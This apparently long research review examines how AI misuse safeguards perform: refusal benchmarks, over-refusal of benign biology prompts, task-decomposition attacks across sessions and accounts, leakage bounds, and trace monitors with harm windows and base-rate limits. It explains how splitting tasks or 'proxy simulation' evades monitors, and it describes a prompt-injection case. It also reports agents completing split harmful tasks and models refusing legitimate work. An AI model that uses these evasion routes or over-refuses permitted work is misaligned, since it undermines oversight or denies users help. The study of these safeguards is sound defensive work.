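When asked only to judge whether each task was acceptable, without carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. Refusals of legitimate work also rose. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Thinking about the risk seems to have helped a little while considerably increasing false alarms, though the filters left few cases to study.

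### Why refusal rates misrank models

A model may look safe only because it refuses everything in a field. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, checked for this with 47 matched sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set keeps the kind of task but changes its biological subject from benign to borderline to dual-use, whereas OpenSafeIntent varies the purpose of the same task. Every prompt retains a legitimate research setting. The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

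Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model distinguished between the subjects, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic from medical testing called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 when the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 when it refuses both at the same rate. The last column of the table shows results from a separate test of 15 prompts that openly seek harm, which any well-designed model should refuse.

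| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Openly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |

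Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished between benign and dual-use subjects. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals but first for J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, but nearly all the increase came from benign prompts because both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

J has a weakness too, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of only 0.13, yet it refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts, and its J rises to 0.92 if those prompts replace the dual-use ones in the calculation. Its developers may have decided that it should help with legitimate research on sensitive subjects. Neither J nor a refusal rate can establish whether such a decision was right.

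Both measures also leave out answers that fall between help and refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged, partial help on 64% of the dual-use prompts. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth. A partial answer might be either a complete method with a warning or just a few harmless generalities, and Weidener and colleagues haven't yet analysed which kind the models gave.

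### Narrower targets for refusal

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models refuse a smaller and more precisely defined set of questions. Experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions in three tiers. The first tier has 249 questions on a very narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. The second has 149 on other research with notable potential for misuse, and the third has 144 that pose no direct risk, including some on harmless aspects of sensitive subjects. Models would refuse questions in the first tier for nearly everyone, answer those in the second for verified researchers, and answer those in the third for anybody.

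An evaluator would no longer need to judge purpose in the first tier, because a good reason wouldn't change the answer. Purpose still matters in the second tier, where Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of "verifying intent, not just identity".

They asked 52 models each question ten times. Refusal rates in the first two tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. The harmless questions these two refused were mostly on sensitive subjects, so their safeguards seem too broad near the boundary and fairly accurate elsewhere.

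Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of BioTIER's harmless questions but 77% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. RefusalBench's prompts are requests for protein-design work, while BioTIER's harmless questions are generally shorter and more conceptual. A refusal rate for "benign biology" means little without a description of the prompts.

These rates can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026 with the same questions and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in the first two tiers had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate had not changed. All four answered almost as many harmless questions as before, or more. Gemini's result is encouraging for narrower targets, since its safeguards became much stricter about risky subjects while it still answered almost as many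 harmless questions.

Narrower targets work when the subject of the request is dangerous, but they offer little protection against a proxy simulation because its sensitive subject never appears in the conversation.

### Asking for the purpose

A model could ask what a request is for. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, provide evidence that explaining a request's purpose helps honest users. They took 398 requests that sounded harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose, based on contexts that human annotators had validated. They measured how much of a checklist of useful, harmless information each of 14 models supplied.

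Given only the request, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information. When the first message included the purpose, they supplied between 25.1% and 72.1%. When a simulated user explained the purpose over a longer conversation, the models supplied between 37.0% and 75.2%. Evidently, when given only the request, the models had withheld information they could have given.

Some of the improvement comes from longer conversations alone. GPT-5.4 rose from 31% to 65% of the checklist when the user gave an explanation, but it also reached 43% when the user only complained, reworded the request or made small talk. The explanation therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. It also made the answers somewhat riskier. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, GPT-5.4's worst answer in each conversation averaged 2.7 with an explanation and 2.1 without one. Four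 other models averaged 3.9 with an explanation.

The explanation in this test was always true, because Zheng and colleagues were studying honest users whom models misunderstand. Their results therefore can't show how often models would believe a false explanation. But a model that sees only the conversation would have no reason to treat the same sentence differently when it came from a liar.

Claims about a user's credentials don't always make models more willing to help. Weidener and colleagues ran some of their prompts with an instruction telling the model that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 42% to 62%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 92% to 100%. This part of the test used only 12 benign prompts, so the increases may be partly due to chance. Both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt with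 or without the claim, which suggests that a filter blocked these prompts regardless of who was asking.

A clarifying question can be useful even when the answer is unverified. It can show which of several things the user meant, prompt an admission, or produce details to compare with the work. A baker asked about the heat-flow program can describe the tin and the oven, and if the user then entered the thermal diffusivity of concrete, an evaluator would have reason to look further. But someone interested in a concrete slab can copy the details from a recipe, run the program for a cake and relabel the axes later, so that all the answers fit the work even though the stated purpose is false. An honest user may also refuse to answer because the work is private.

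The user's reaction to a refusal may not reveal much about their motive either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, gave 480 participants identical requests and asked them to imagine having either a benign or a malicious motive. The motive had almost no effect on how they rated the replies, although people playing a part may not react as real wrongdoers would. The kind of reply mattered far more, and vague, partial answers drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The researchers conclude that developers should work on better refusals instead of trying to detect intent. Users may well prefer a partial answer, but that doesn't make it safe, as the grades for vague answers in OpenSafeIntent showed.

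## How splitting a task hides its goal

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller requests, each of which an AI system can answer without knowing the whole task. A user who does this may never have to give a purpose, true or false, because few people wonder why somebody wants, for example, a list of restaurants. An evaluator may then see only harmless pieces and not know what they are for.

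### What counts as a decomposition

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a formal definition. A user has a goal h and sends requests q₁ to qₖ. They form a decomposition of h if

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish", and ⊭ means "is not enough to accomplish". The requests together achieve the goal, but no single request does. The paper applies this to harmful goals, but the formula fits harmless ones too.

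Suppose Ana is planning a surprise party for Sam. She asks an AI system which restaurants have a private room for 30 people, how to word a message to old school friends, and which songs were popular in 1998. No single answer is enough for a party, but together they cover most of the planning.

The definition concerns what requests achieve, but a request can reveal a goal without achieving it. If Ana asks how to ice "Surprise, Sam!" onto a cake, the answer won't produce a party, but the request reveals that she is planning one. Splitting a task therefore hides its goal only if each piece also looks ordinary by itself.

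Requests that look ordinary separately can be informative together. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning a surprise party, and each of seven requests is twice as likely to come from a party planner as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, a single request raises the probability of a party from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too small a change to notice. If the requests are independent evidence, all seven multiply the odds by 128 and raise the probability to about 11%. The harmful tasks in the benchmark consist of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, so an evaluator who reads each request separately could miss a lot of evidence.

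Proxy simulation can hide a goal even from an evaluator who sees every request. Someone who collected all the pieces of Ana's plan could work out that it was for a party, but every request in the cake example would still fit a baking project, because the user relabels the axes on paper.

### One conversation, several sessions, several accounts

If Ana makes all her requests in one conversation, a filter that checks one message at a time will miss the connection between them, but a monitor that reads the whole conversation could find it. The monitor would have to separate the related requests from any unrelated ones in between, and it might not have enough evidence until the system had answered most of the related ones.

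If Ana starts a new conversation for each request, neither a model without memory nor a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can connect the requests. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that existing defences typically assume the monitor can see the relevant history. The company can still collect the conversations if Ana uses one account, but it has to work out which of them belong together.

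The company also never sees the finished product when a user collects answers in separate sessions and combines them elsewhere. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) contrasts this with a series of changes to one shared program, where a reviewer could at least read the combined result.

If someone splits a task across several accounts, the company also loses the link between the subtasks, because each account might belong to a different person with one ordinary question. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that someone might also use different models for different subtasks. If those models belong to different companies, no company has the full record.

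Isak and Dressman measured how much the first two arrangements matter. They took two harmful tasks that an expert had already divided and gave the same subtasks to nine models in three ways. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model checked the results against a list of components, and the researchers set the threshold for success at half the list.

| How the models received the subtasks | Average success |
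|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One at a time in one conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate session | 37.4% |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the subtasks were in separate sessions. This supports Isak and Dressman's explanation that models recognise a harmful purpose more easily when they can see the whole task. But success did not rise meaningfully for two of the nine models, and two tasks are too few to estimate the effect on misuse in general.

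The experiment did not include separate accounts, but they would probably have made no difference to the models, because a new account looks the same as a new session to a model without memory.

### Why ordinary projects look the same

Almost everyone divides projects into smaller tasks. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robot builder who asks separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem unrelated, but the answers all go into one machine. People also return to a project on different days, or share it among colleagues who each know only their own part.

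AI products also split tasks. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent plans how to answer a query and passes parts of it to other agents, which work in parallel. An evaluator who treated splitting as suspicious would flag the system's normal operation. The misuse monitoring benchmark includes 583 benign decompositions alongside its 582 harmful ones, so a monitor can't do well by flagging every split task.

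Splitting a task can hide important context even when nobody intends it to. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents 300 tasks with innocent instructions that could still lead to harm, for instance because a website was fraudulent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. This rose to 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work and Claude carried out the pieces. The rate was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs, so the increase was not simply due to another model giving the orders.

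The single agent could take only 15 steps, while the pair could take up to 25, which may account for some of the increase. But Ding and colleagues also found that Claude could not recover the user's original intention from all the subtasks joined together. Seeing every subtask may therefore not be enough to identify the goal, because splitting the task can leave out information that an evaluator needs.

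### Measuring what the answers give away

Safety tests usually check whether any single answer breaks a rule, so they can miss harm that comes from several acceptable answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much closer the answers bring somebody to knowledge that the provider wants to withhold. They call this impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p(after) × ln[p(after) / p(before)]

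Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities the person assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after using the AI system, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If the answers raise this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If they raise it from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is only about 0.02. Both increases are ninefold, so the logarithm is 2.20 in each case. Multiplying by p(after) makes the leakage much larger for somebody who is now nearly certain than for somebody who still knows almost nothing.

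A provider can't normally see what a user believes. In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues put a second language model in the user's place and gave it multiple-choice questions, so they could directly calculate the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

A card game shows how leakage adds up. A dealer draws one card from a deck of 16, made up of the jack, queen, king and ace of each suit, and the player must not learn which card it is. Because this rule covers every card in the deck, the leakage is the sum of the scores for all 16. The player asks whether the card is red, and the dealer answers truthfully. Eight cards remain possible, and the probability of each has risen from 1/16 to 1/8, so the leakage is 8 × 1/8 × ln 2, or about 0.69.

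The player could also ask whether the card is a heart or a spade, whether it is a king or an ace, and whether it is a jack or a king. Any one of these answers alone would leak 0.69 and leave eight possible cards. All four answers together identify the card and leak ln 16, or 2.77, which is four times 0.69.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If no single answer can leak more than ε on average, then for k answers

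total expected leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another. D is zero in the card game because the card fixes every answer, so once somebody knows the card, one answer reveals nothing further about another.

D can be large when answers are informative only in combination. Suppose Sam finds a note that reads "The party starts when the film ends" and another that reads "The film ends at nine". Sam can learn almost nothing about when the party starts from either note alone, but can work out the exact time from both. A limit on what each note may reveal would not have kept the start time secret.

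Even when D is zero, small leaks can add up to a large one. If each answer may leak up to 0.05, then 40 answers may leak up to 2, about as much as raising someone's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9. A provider that wants to limit the total has to set a much stricter limit on each answer.

### What a guarantee costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues illustrate how a system could guarantee such a limit by adapting a survey technique that adds randomness to respondents' answers to protect their privacy. The system returns the model's answer with a probability equal to the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage, capped at 1. Otherwise, it returns something safe, such as a blank.

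If the worst-case leakage is 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system answers one time in ten. The worst case covers every question anyone might ask, so the system answers a request for a cake recipe with the same probability as a dangerous question. If a blank response is worth nothing to an honest user, the system loses nine-tenths of its value to that user.

The system has to answer less often if the limit covers several answers. When D is zero, keeping the total leak from ten answers within 0.05 means each may leak only 0.005, so the system answers one time in 100.

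A company could use the mechanism only for risky questions and answer the rest normally. But someone would have to decide which questions are risky, and the pieces of a split task may all look ordinary. Mechanisms other than random blanks face a similar trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any mechanism that provides the guarantee, honest users can learn a lot only to the extent that what they want to know differs from what the provider must withhold.

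The proofs depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. The provider must know which questions and answers are forbidden and what users might already believe. It must also have a reply that leaks nothing, such as a random blank. An ordinary refusal might leak information. If the card dealer refused to answer only when a guess was correct, the refusal would reveal the card.

The composition bound covers a fixed set of up to k questions, and the mechanism handles each one without information about the others. But a real user can choose each question after reading the previous answer. A real provider would also have to count each person's questions, and a person could restart the count by opening a second account.

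Proxy simulation makes the assumption about prior beliefs particularly difficult. A temperature curve for a cake reveals something about a slab only to a person who knows how the two correspond. If a provider accounted for people with that knowledge, it would have to treat answers about heat flow, and about anything else that obeys the same equation, as possible leaks about slabs. If it didn't account for them, its guarantee would not cover proxy simulation.

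Leakage also measures only what someone learns, but an agent can send messages and change files, so it may complete a harmful task without teaching the user anything.

### Testing agents one step at a time

Kothamasu and colleagues tested this kind of work with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. The tasks fall into eight categories, such as financial crime and tampering with records. Each takes several steps that depend on one another, and the researchers designed the tasks so that every step could look harmless by itself. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

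The researchers gave every subtask to three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Without the full task or the neighbouring subtasks, the guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks benign. The researchers checked 150 subtasks by hand and agreed with each guard on at least 94% of them. The labels therefore seem correct, given the information the guards had.

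With a flag rate of about 3% per subtask, a task with six subtasks would have about a 17% chance of triggering at least one flag if flags were independent. But a company couldn't act on every flag without knowing how often the guards flag the steps of honest office work. DecompBench doesn't measure that rate because all 253 of its tasks are harmful.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave the tasks to seven agents, first whole and then split. They cleared the conversation between subtasks, so an agent could learn about earlier steps only from changes it had made to files and other parts of the workplace. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks, and as completed only if the agent met every condition for success.

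| Result | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by six of the agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed by six of the agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Completed by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents in the first group, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused nearly all the tasks they were given whole, so they could recognise the harmful goals when they saw them. Refusal rates were low for split tasks mostly because the agents lacked evidence of those goals. An agent that knows only that a step looks harmless is right to help with it.

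Splitting also makes the work easier, which complicates the comparison with whole tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B neither refused nor completed about 60% of the whole tasks, so some of its improvement probably came from the smaller jobs. This matters less for the other six agents, because most of their failures on whole tasks were refusals. On split tasks, between 68% and 97% of each agent's failures occurred because it couldn't do the work, so more capable agents might complete more split tasks.

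A harmful user still needed a capable agent. The researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model modified to remove its refusals, and it completed none of them, though it never refused. Splitting a task can let someone get help from a strong model that would have refused the whole task, and a weak model without safeguards can't replace that help.

The tests used one simulated workplace, and nearly half the tasks involved financial crime or tampering with audits. The completion rates don't measure how often such misuse would succeed elsewhere, or how often people attempt it.

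### When the agent can see the whole task

An agent that works on all the steps is more likely to recognise the goal. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. The tasks cover nine kinds of risk, including users who split a harmful goal into subtasks that look safe. On those tasks, an agent counted as safe only if it detected the harmful intent and refused, or stopped before doing anything harmful. The researchers excluded runs that failed for technical reasons before anything unsafe happened.

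On average, the agents were safe in 33.8% of these cases, but the results ranged from 1.5% to 98.5%. Newer versions did better in all four model families where the test included more than one version.

| Model family | Safe rate, from older to newer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 47.1% (3.5), 83.8% (4), 98.5% (4.5) |
| GPT | 25.0% (GPT-5), 77.9% (GPT-5.1) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.5% (2.5), 66.2% (3) |
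| DeepSeek | 5.9% (V3.1), 19.1% (V3.2) |

The remaining four agents, which used Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, were safe in fewer than 6% of cases. The low average is therefore a poor measure of the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score shows that the cases usually contained enough evidence for a model to identify the goal.

A language model judged the runs. Its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers on 202 of the 210 runs where the reviewers agreed, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such large differences. The researchers have since revised some of the published cases, and repeating the test could give somewhat different figures.

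The contrast with DecompBench suggests that agents recognise a split goal much better when they can see all its parts. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, models and definitions of success. Isak and Dressman's experiment is a better test because it kept the subtasks the same, and it found a smaller effect.

A high safe rate in LPS-Bench could also come from excessive caution, since an agent that refused every case of this kind would score 100%. Chen and colleagues ran some harmless versions of their tasks, but only to see whether a safety instruction made four Llama and Qwen models less useful. They did not test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also refuse a harmless project split into similar pieces, such as the robot with its battery, motor and sensors.

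## Monitors that read the whole sequence of steps

A company can use a separate monitor, instead of relying on the agent, to notice what a series of requests adds up to. The monitor reads the trace as it grows and flags it if the work starts to look harmful. Aniruddh Pramod, James Oldfield and Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford tested how well this works in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, released in October 2026.

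One study ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 traces. In some traces, an agent carries out a harmful task that the user has split into pieces. In others, it carries out ordinary tasks with a similar structure, or starts a harmful task but then refuses to continue. The rest involve prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction to the agent in an email, a web page or another tool result.

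### The parts of a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by what it sees, how often it gives a score, and what it scores. The company then chooses a threshold θ, and the monitor flags the trace at the first message whose score reaches it:

t* = the earliest message t for which score(t) ≥ θ

In most of the tests, a language model rated the material from 1 to 10. The researchers usually asked it five times and averaged the ratings. Four of the configurations show how the parts can vary.

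| Monitor | What it sees | What it scores | When it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's current message | The action in that message | At each agent message |
| Conversation | Everything so far | How malicious the tasks are, taken together | At every message |
| Action | Everything so far | How malicious the agent's current action is | At each agent message |
| Excerpt | The user's first message and some quotations from the trace | How suspicious the quotations make the agent look | At each agent message |

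The excerpt monitor uses one model call to select at least five relevant quotations and another to score them without the rest of the trace. Most of the other 13 configurations were prompts from earlier research, and three were guard-model setups.

These choices limit what a monitor can do, no matter how capable it is. For instance, a monitor that scores only the agent's messages can't flag a user's request.

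A monitor that re-reads the whole trace at every message processes far more text than one that reads each message once. For a trace of 30 equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents that use tools, notes that a typical session with the coding agent Claude Code runs to more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The AgentTrust monitor stores earlier verdicts so that it doesn't have to re-evaluate the whole session at each step.

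Longer reasoning didn't reliably make monitors more accurate. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with versions that told the monitor to reason step by step before scoring. The added instruction made Qwen3.6 27B write 38 to 113 times as much text and score slightly less accurately, while Gemma 4 26B became slightly more accurate.

### How well monitors rank traces

A common measure of a monitor is its AUC ("area under the curve"). Each trace is represented by the highest score the monitor gave it, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

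Suppose two harmful traces have top scores of 9 and 6, and three benign ones have 7, 2 and 1. The harmful trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one benign trace, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 6 would catch both harmful traces but also flag one benign trace. A threshold of 8 would flag no benign traces but catch only one harmful trace. The AUC summarises the ranking but does not determine which threshold to use.

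The next table gives results with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, as the monitor. Recall is measured at the most sensitive threshold that flagged no more than 10% of benign traces.

| Monitor | AUC on split tasks | Recall on split tasks | AUC on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 |
| Conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 |
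| Excerpt | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 |

On split tasks, monitors that could use the history caught far more harmful traces than the one that couldn't. With Gemma as the monitor, recall was only one to five percentage points lower on the half of harmful traces that also had unrelated, harmless requests mixed in, even though these could have made the connection between steps harder to see.

The single-message monitor still did surprisingly well, given that the pieces of a split task are supposed to look harmless. In Kothamasu and colleagues' work, guard models labelled about 97% of subtasks benign. One possible reason the monitor did better than expected is that the model that wrote these traces knew the user's goal and sometimes had the agent act on it before the user asked.

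Pramod and colleagues checked whether this had made detection too easy by regenerating 50 harmful traces without telling the model the goal. The conversation monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the new versions, and most of its first flags were on the user's messages, which hadn't changed. So this monitor didn't depend on the leak. The check didn't cover monitors that receive only the agent's actions, where a leak would matter more.

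### Judging the conversation or the action

The conversation monitor had the highest AUC of the four on split tasks but did little better than guessing on prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a recipe from a web page that contains a hidden line telling any AI system to order 40 pizzas. One agent orders the pizzas, while another ignores the line and summarises the recipe. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation finds the same suspicious instruction in both traces, while one that judges the agent's actions finds a pizza order only in the first.

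All injection traces in the benchmark, including the benign ones, contain a planted instruction. The conversation monitor gave 63% of the benign traces the maximum score of 10, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones. The action monitor received the same text at each agent message but was prompted with a different question, and its AUC was 0.985.

On split tasks, changing the question barely changed the AUC, because the user's requests were already good evidence of the goal. Judging actions helps when an agent with a harmful goal does something an honest agent wouldn't. In a proxy simulation, neither question would help a monitor tell the person with a cake from the person with a slab.

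### The harm window

A monitor can recognise a harmful task and still flag it at the wrong time. Nobody can take back a message the agent sent before the flag, but flagging the trace at the first hint of trouble may interrupt work that would have turned out to be harmless.

Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the user's harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

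Suppose somebody wants to spoil Ana's surprise party by telling Sam about it, and splits the job into small requests to an agent:

| Message | What the agent does | Effect of a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Looks up Sam's email address | Too early |
| 8 | Drafts a note that gives away the party | Too early |
| 13 | Says it will open Ana's private plans without permission | In the window, which opens here |
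| 21 | Says it will send Sam the note | In the window |
| 22 | Sends the note | In the window, which closes here |
| 24 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

The draft doesn't start the window, because an unsent note does no harm. The window is ten messages long, the median for split tasks in the benchmark. For prompt injection the median is two, because the agent acts on the planted instruction almost as soon as it reads it.

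The researchers gave each monitor the threshold that put the most first flags inside the window while flagging at most 10% of benign traces. This is generous to the monitors, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. They also set the threshold in advance, using 58 held-out benign traces. Both sets of results below use split tasks, with Gemma as the monitor.

| Monitor | In the window, best threshold | In the window, threshold set in advance | Too early, threshold set in advance |
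|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| Conversation | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| Action | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Excerpt | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

Even at the best threshold, the action monitor's first flag fell in the window in only 43% of harmful traces, and the excerpt monitor's did in about half. The highest figure for any configuration was 54%, with Qwen3.6 27B as the monitor. The action monitor's 43% and its 94% recall may come from different thresholds, so no single threshold necessarily achieves both.

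A stricter threshold can improve the timing. If the monitor gives the draft at message 8 a score of 5 and the private plans at message 13 a score of 8, a threshold of 5 flags the trace too early and a threshold of 7 flags it in the window. But it will miss some traces altogether.

The action monitor's 58 calibration traces were a somewhat unlucky sample, and the resulting threshold flagged 13% of the other benign traces. Over 500 random choices of calibration traces, the monitor averaged 26%, still below the single-message monitor's 33%. A monitor that has read the history may flag traces sooner, which helps it catch more of them but often means its first flag comes before the window.

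*StepGuard* (2026) also found that judging a whole trace and judging a single step are different skills. Guard models designed for agents did better than general ones on some tests of whole traces, but this advantage didn't consistently carry over to single steps. One such model, AgentDoG, judged whole traces better than the general model it was built from, but single steps worse.

A proxy simulation may have no harm window, because the agent may never do anything harmful in itself. Similarly, in 105 of the benchmark's 1,164 harmful split-task traces, the labelling model found no action that was harmful in itself. Pramod and colleagues left those traces out of the recall and window figures, so those figures don't cover the cases most like proxy simulation.

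### Why the first flag comes early

Each of these monitors flagged late on no more than 3% of harmful traces, so nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation for the harmful task, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for information about a target. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably a little late. Only one was on a trace that contained nothing harmful up to that point.

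Most of these monitors had therefore detected something real, and their flags counted as early because of how the window was defined. Opening the window four messages sooner raises the action monitor's share from 43% to 58% and the excerpt monitor's from 50% to 63%. Opening it 16 messages sooner raises both above 80%.

Part of the conversation monitor's poor timing comes from how timing is measured. The monitor scores every message and often flags the user's request just before the agent agrees to it, but the window can only open on an agent message. Counting only its scores on agent messages raised its best result from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's. In practice, a flag on the request might be more useful than one on the reply, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

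Whether a company should act on preparation depends on how often honest users do the same things. A friend writing a speech for Sam's party might also look up Sam's email address and draft something that gives away the surprise. The benchmark's limit on false alarms offers some protection, since a monitor that flagged every draft would exceed it. But the benchmark's benign traces are ordinary tasks, and few are likely to include the same preparation for an innocent reason.

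### When the agent refuses

The matched refusals test whether a monitor reacts to what an agent does or to what the user wants. Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful traces up to a chosen point and had the agent decline to continue. In one version, the agent refuses where it would first have committed to something harmful, so it does no harm.

On most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces, although their thresholds were set to flag only 10% of ordinary benign ones. Almost all of the flags came before the refusal, on the same preparation that produced early flags in the harmful traces.

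The conversation monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the refusals on nine of the ten models that ran it. Most of these models also scored the refusal message itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a series of requests looks like fraud, a monitor that assesses the purpose of those requests treats the refusal as further evidence of fraud.

Such a flag may still be useful evidence about the user, but a company should keep it separate from flags on ongoing work.

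### When most flags are wrong

With a recall of 94.3% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the action monitor would be correct in about nine of every ten flags on a benchmark where half the traces are harmful. Harmful traces are much rarer in real use. Suppose one trace in 10,000 is harmful and a company runs the monitor on a million of them.

| | Traces | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | about 94 |
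| Benign | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Only about one flag in 1,060 is correct, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio for a flag is the recall divided by the false-positive rate (*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, 2025). Here that is 9.43, which raises the odds of a harmful goal from 1:9,999 to about 1:1,060. A flag makes a harmful goal about nine times as likely, but the starting probability was so low that the trace is still almost certainly benign. If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

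The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for hidden goals. If one trace in 1,000 were harmful, about one flag in 107 would be correct. If one trace in 100,000 were harmful, about one flag in 10,600 would be correct. For a rough sense of scale, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy, although that figure measures what the model writes rather than what users intend.

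Refusals would hardly change the workload. Even if the agent ended all 100 harmful tasks by refusing and the monitor flagged half of them, that would add at most 50 flags to nearly 100,000.

Computer security has long had this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that an intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious computer commands raised many more false alarms than its developers had expected. The paper recommends having analysts sort through the false alarms rather than making the detector stricter, because a stricter detector might miss real attacks. That's reasonable for a few hundred alerts, but much less so for 100,000.

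For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could flag only about one benign trace in 10,600. Raising the threshold may not achieve that. Pramod and colleagues tested Gemma as a single-message, conversation and action monitor on both kinds of misuse. In five of the six cases, no usable threshold kept false positives to 2%, because too many benign traces had the maximum score.

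Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar problem on split tasks because it gave only whole-number scores. As an action monitor with a threshold of 9, it flagged 14.5% of benign traces. With a threshold of 10, it flagged none, but its recall was 55%.

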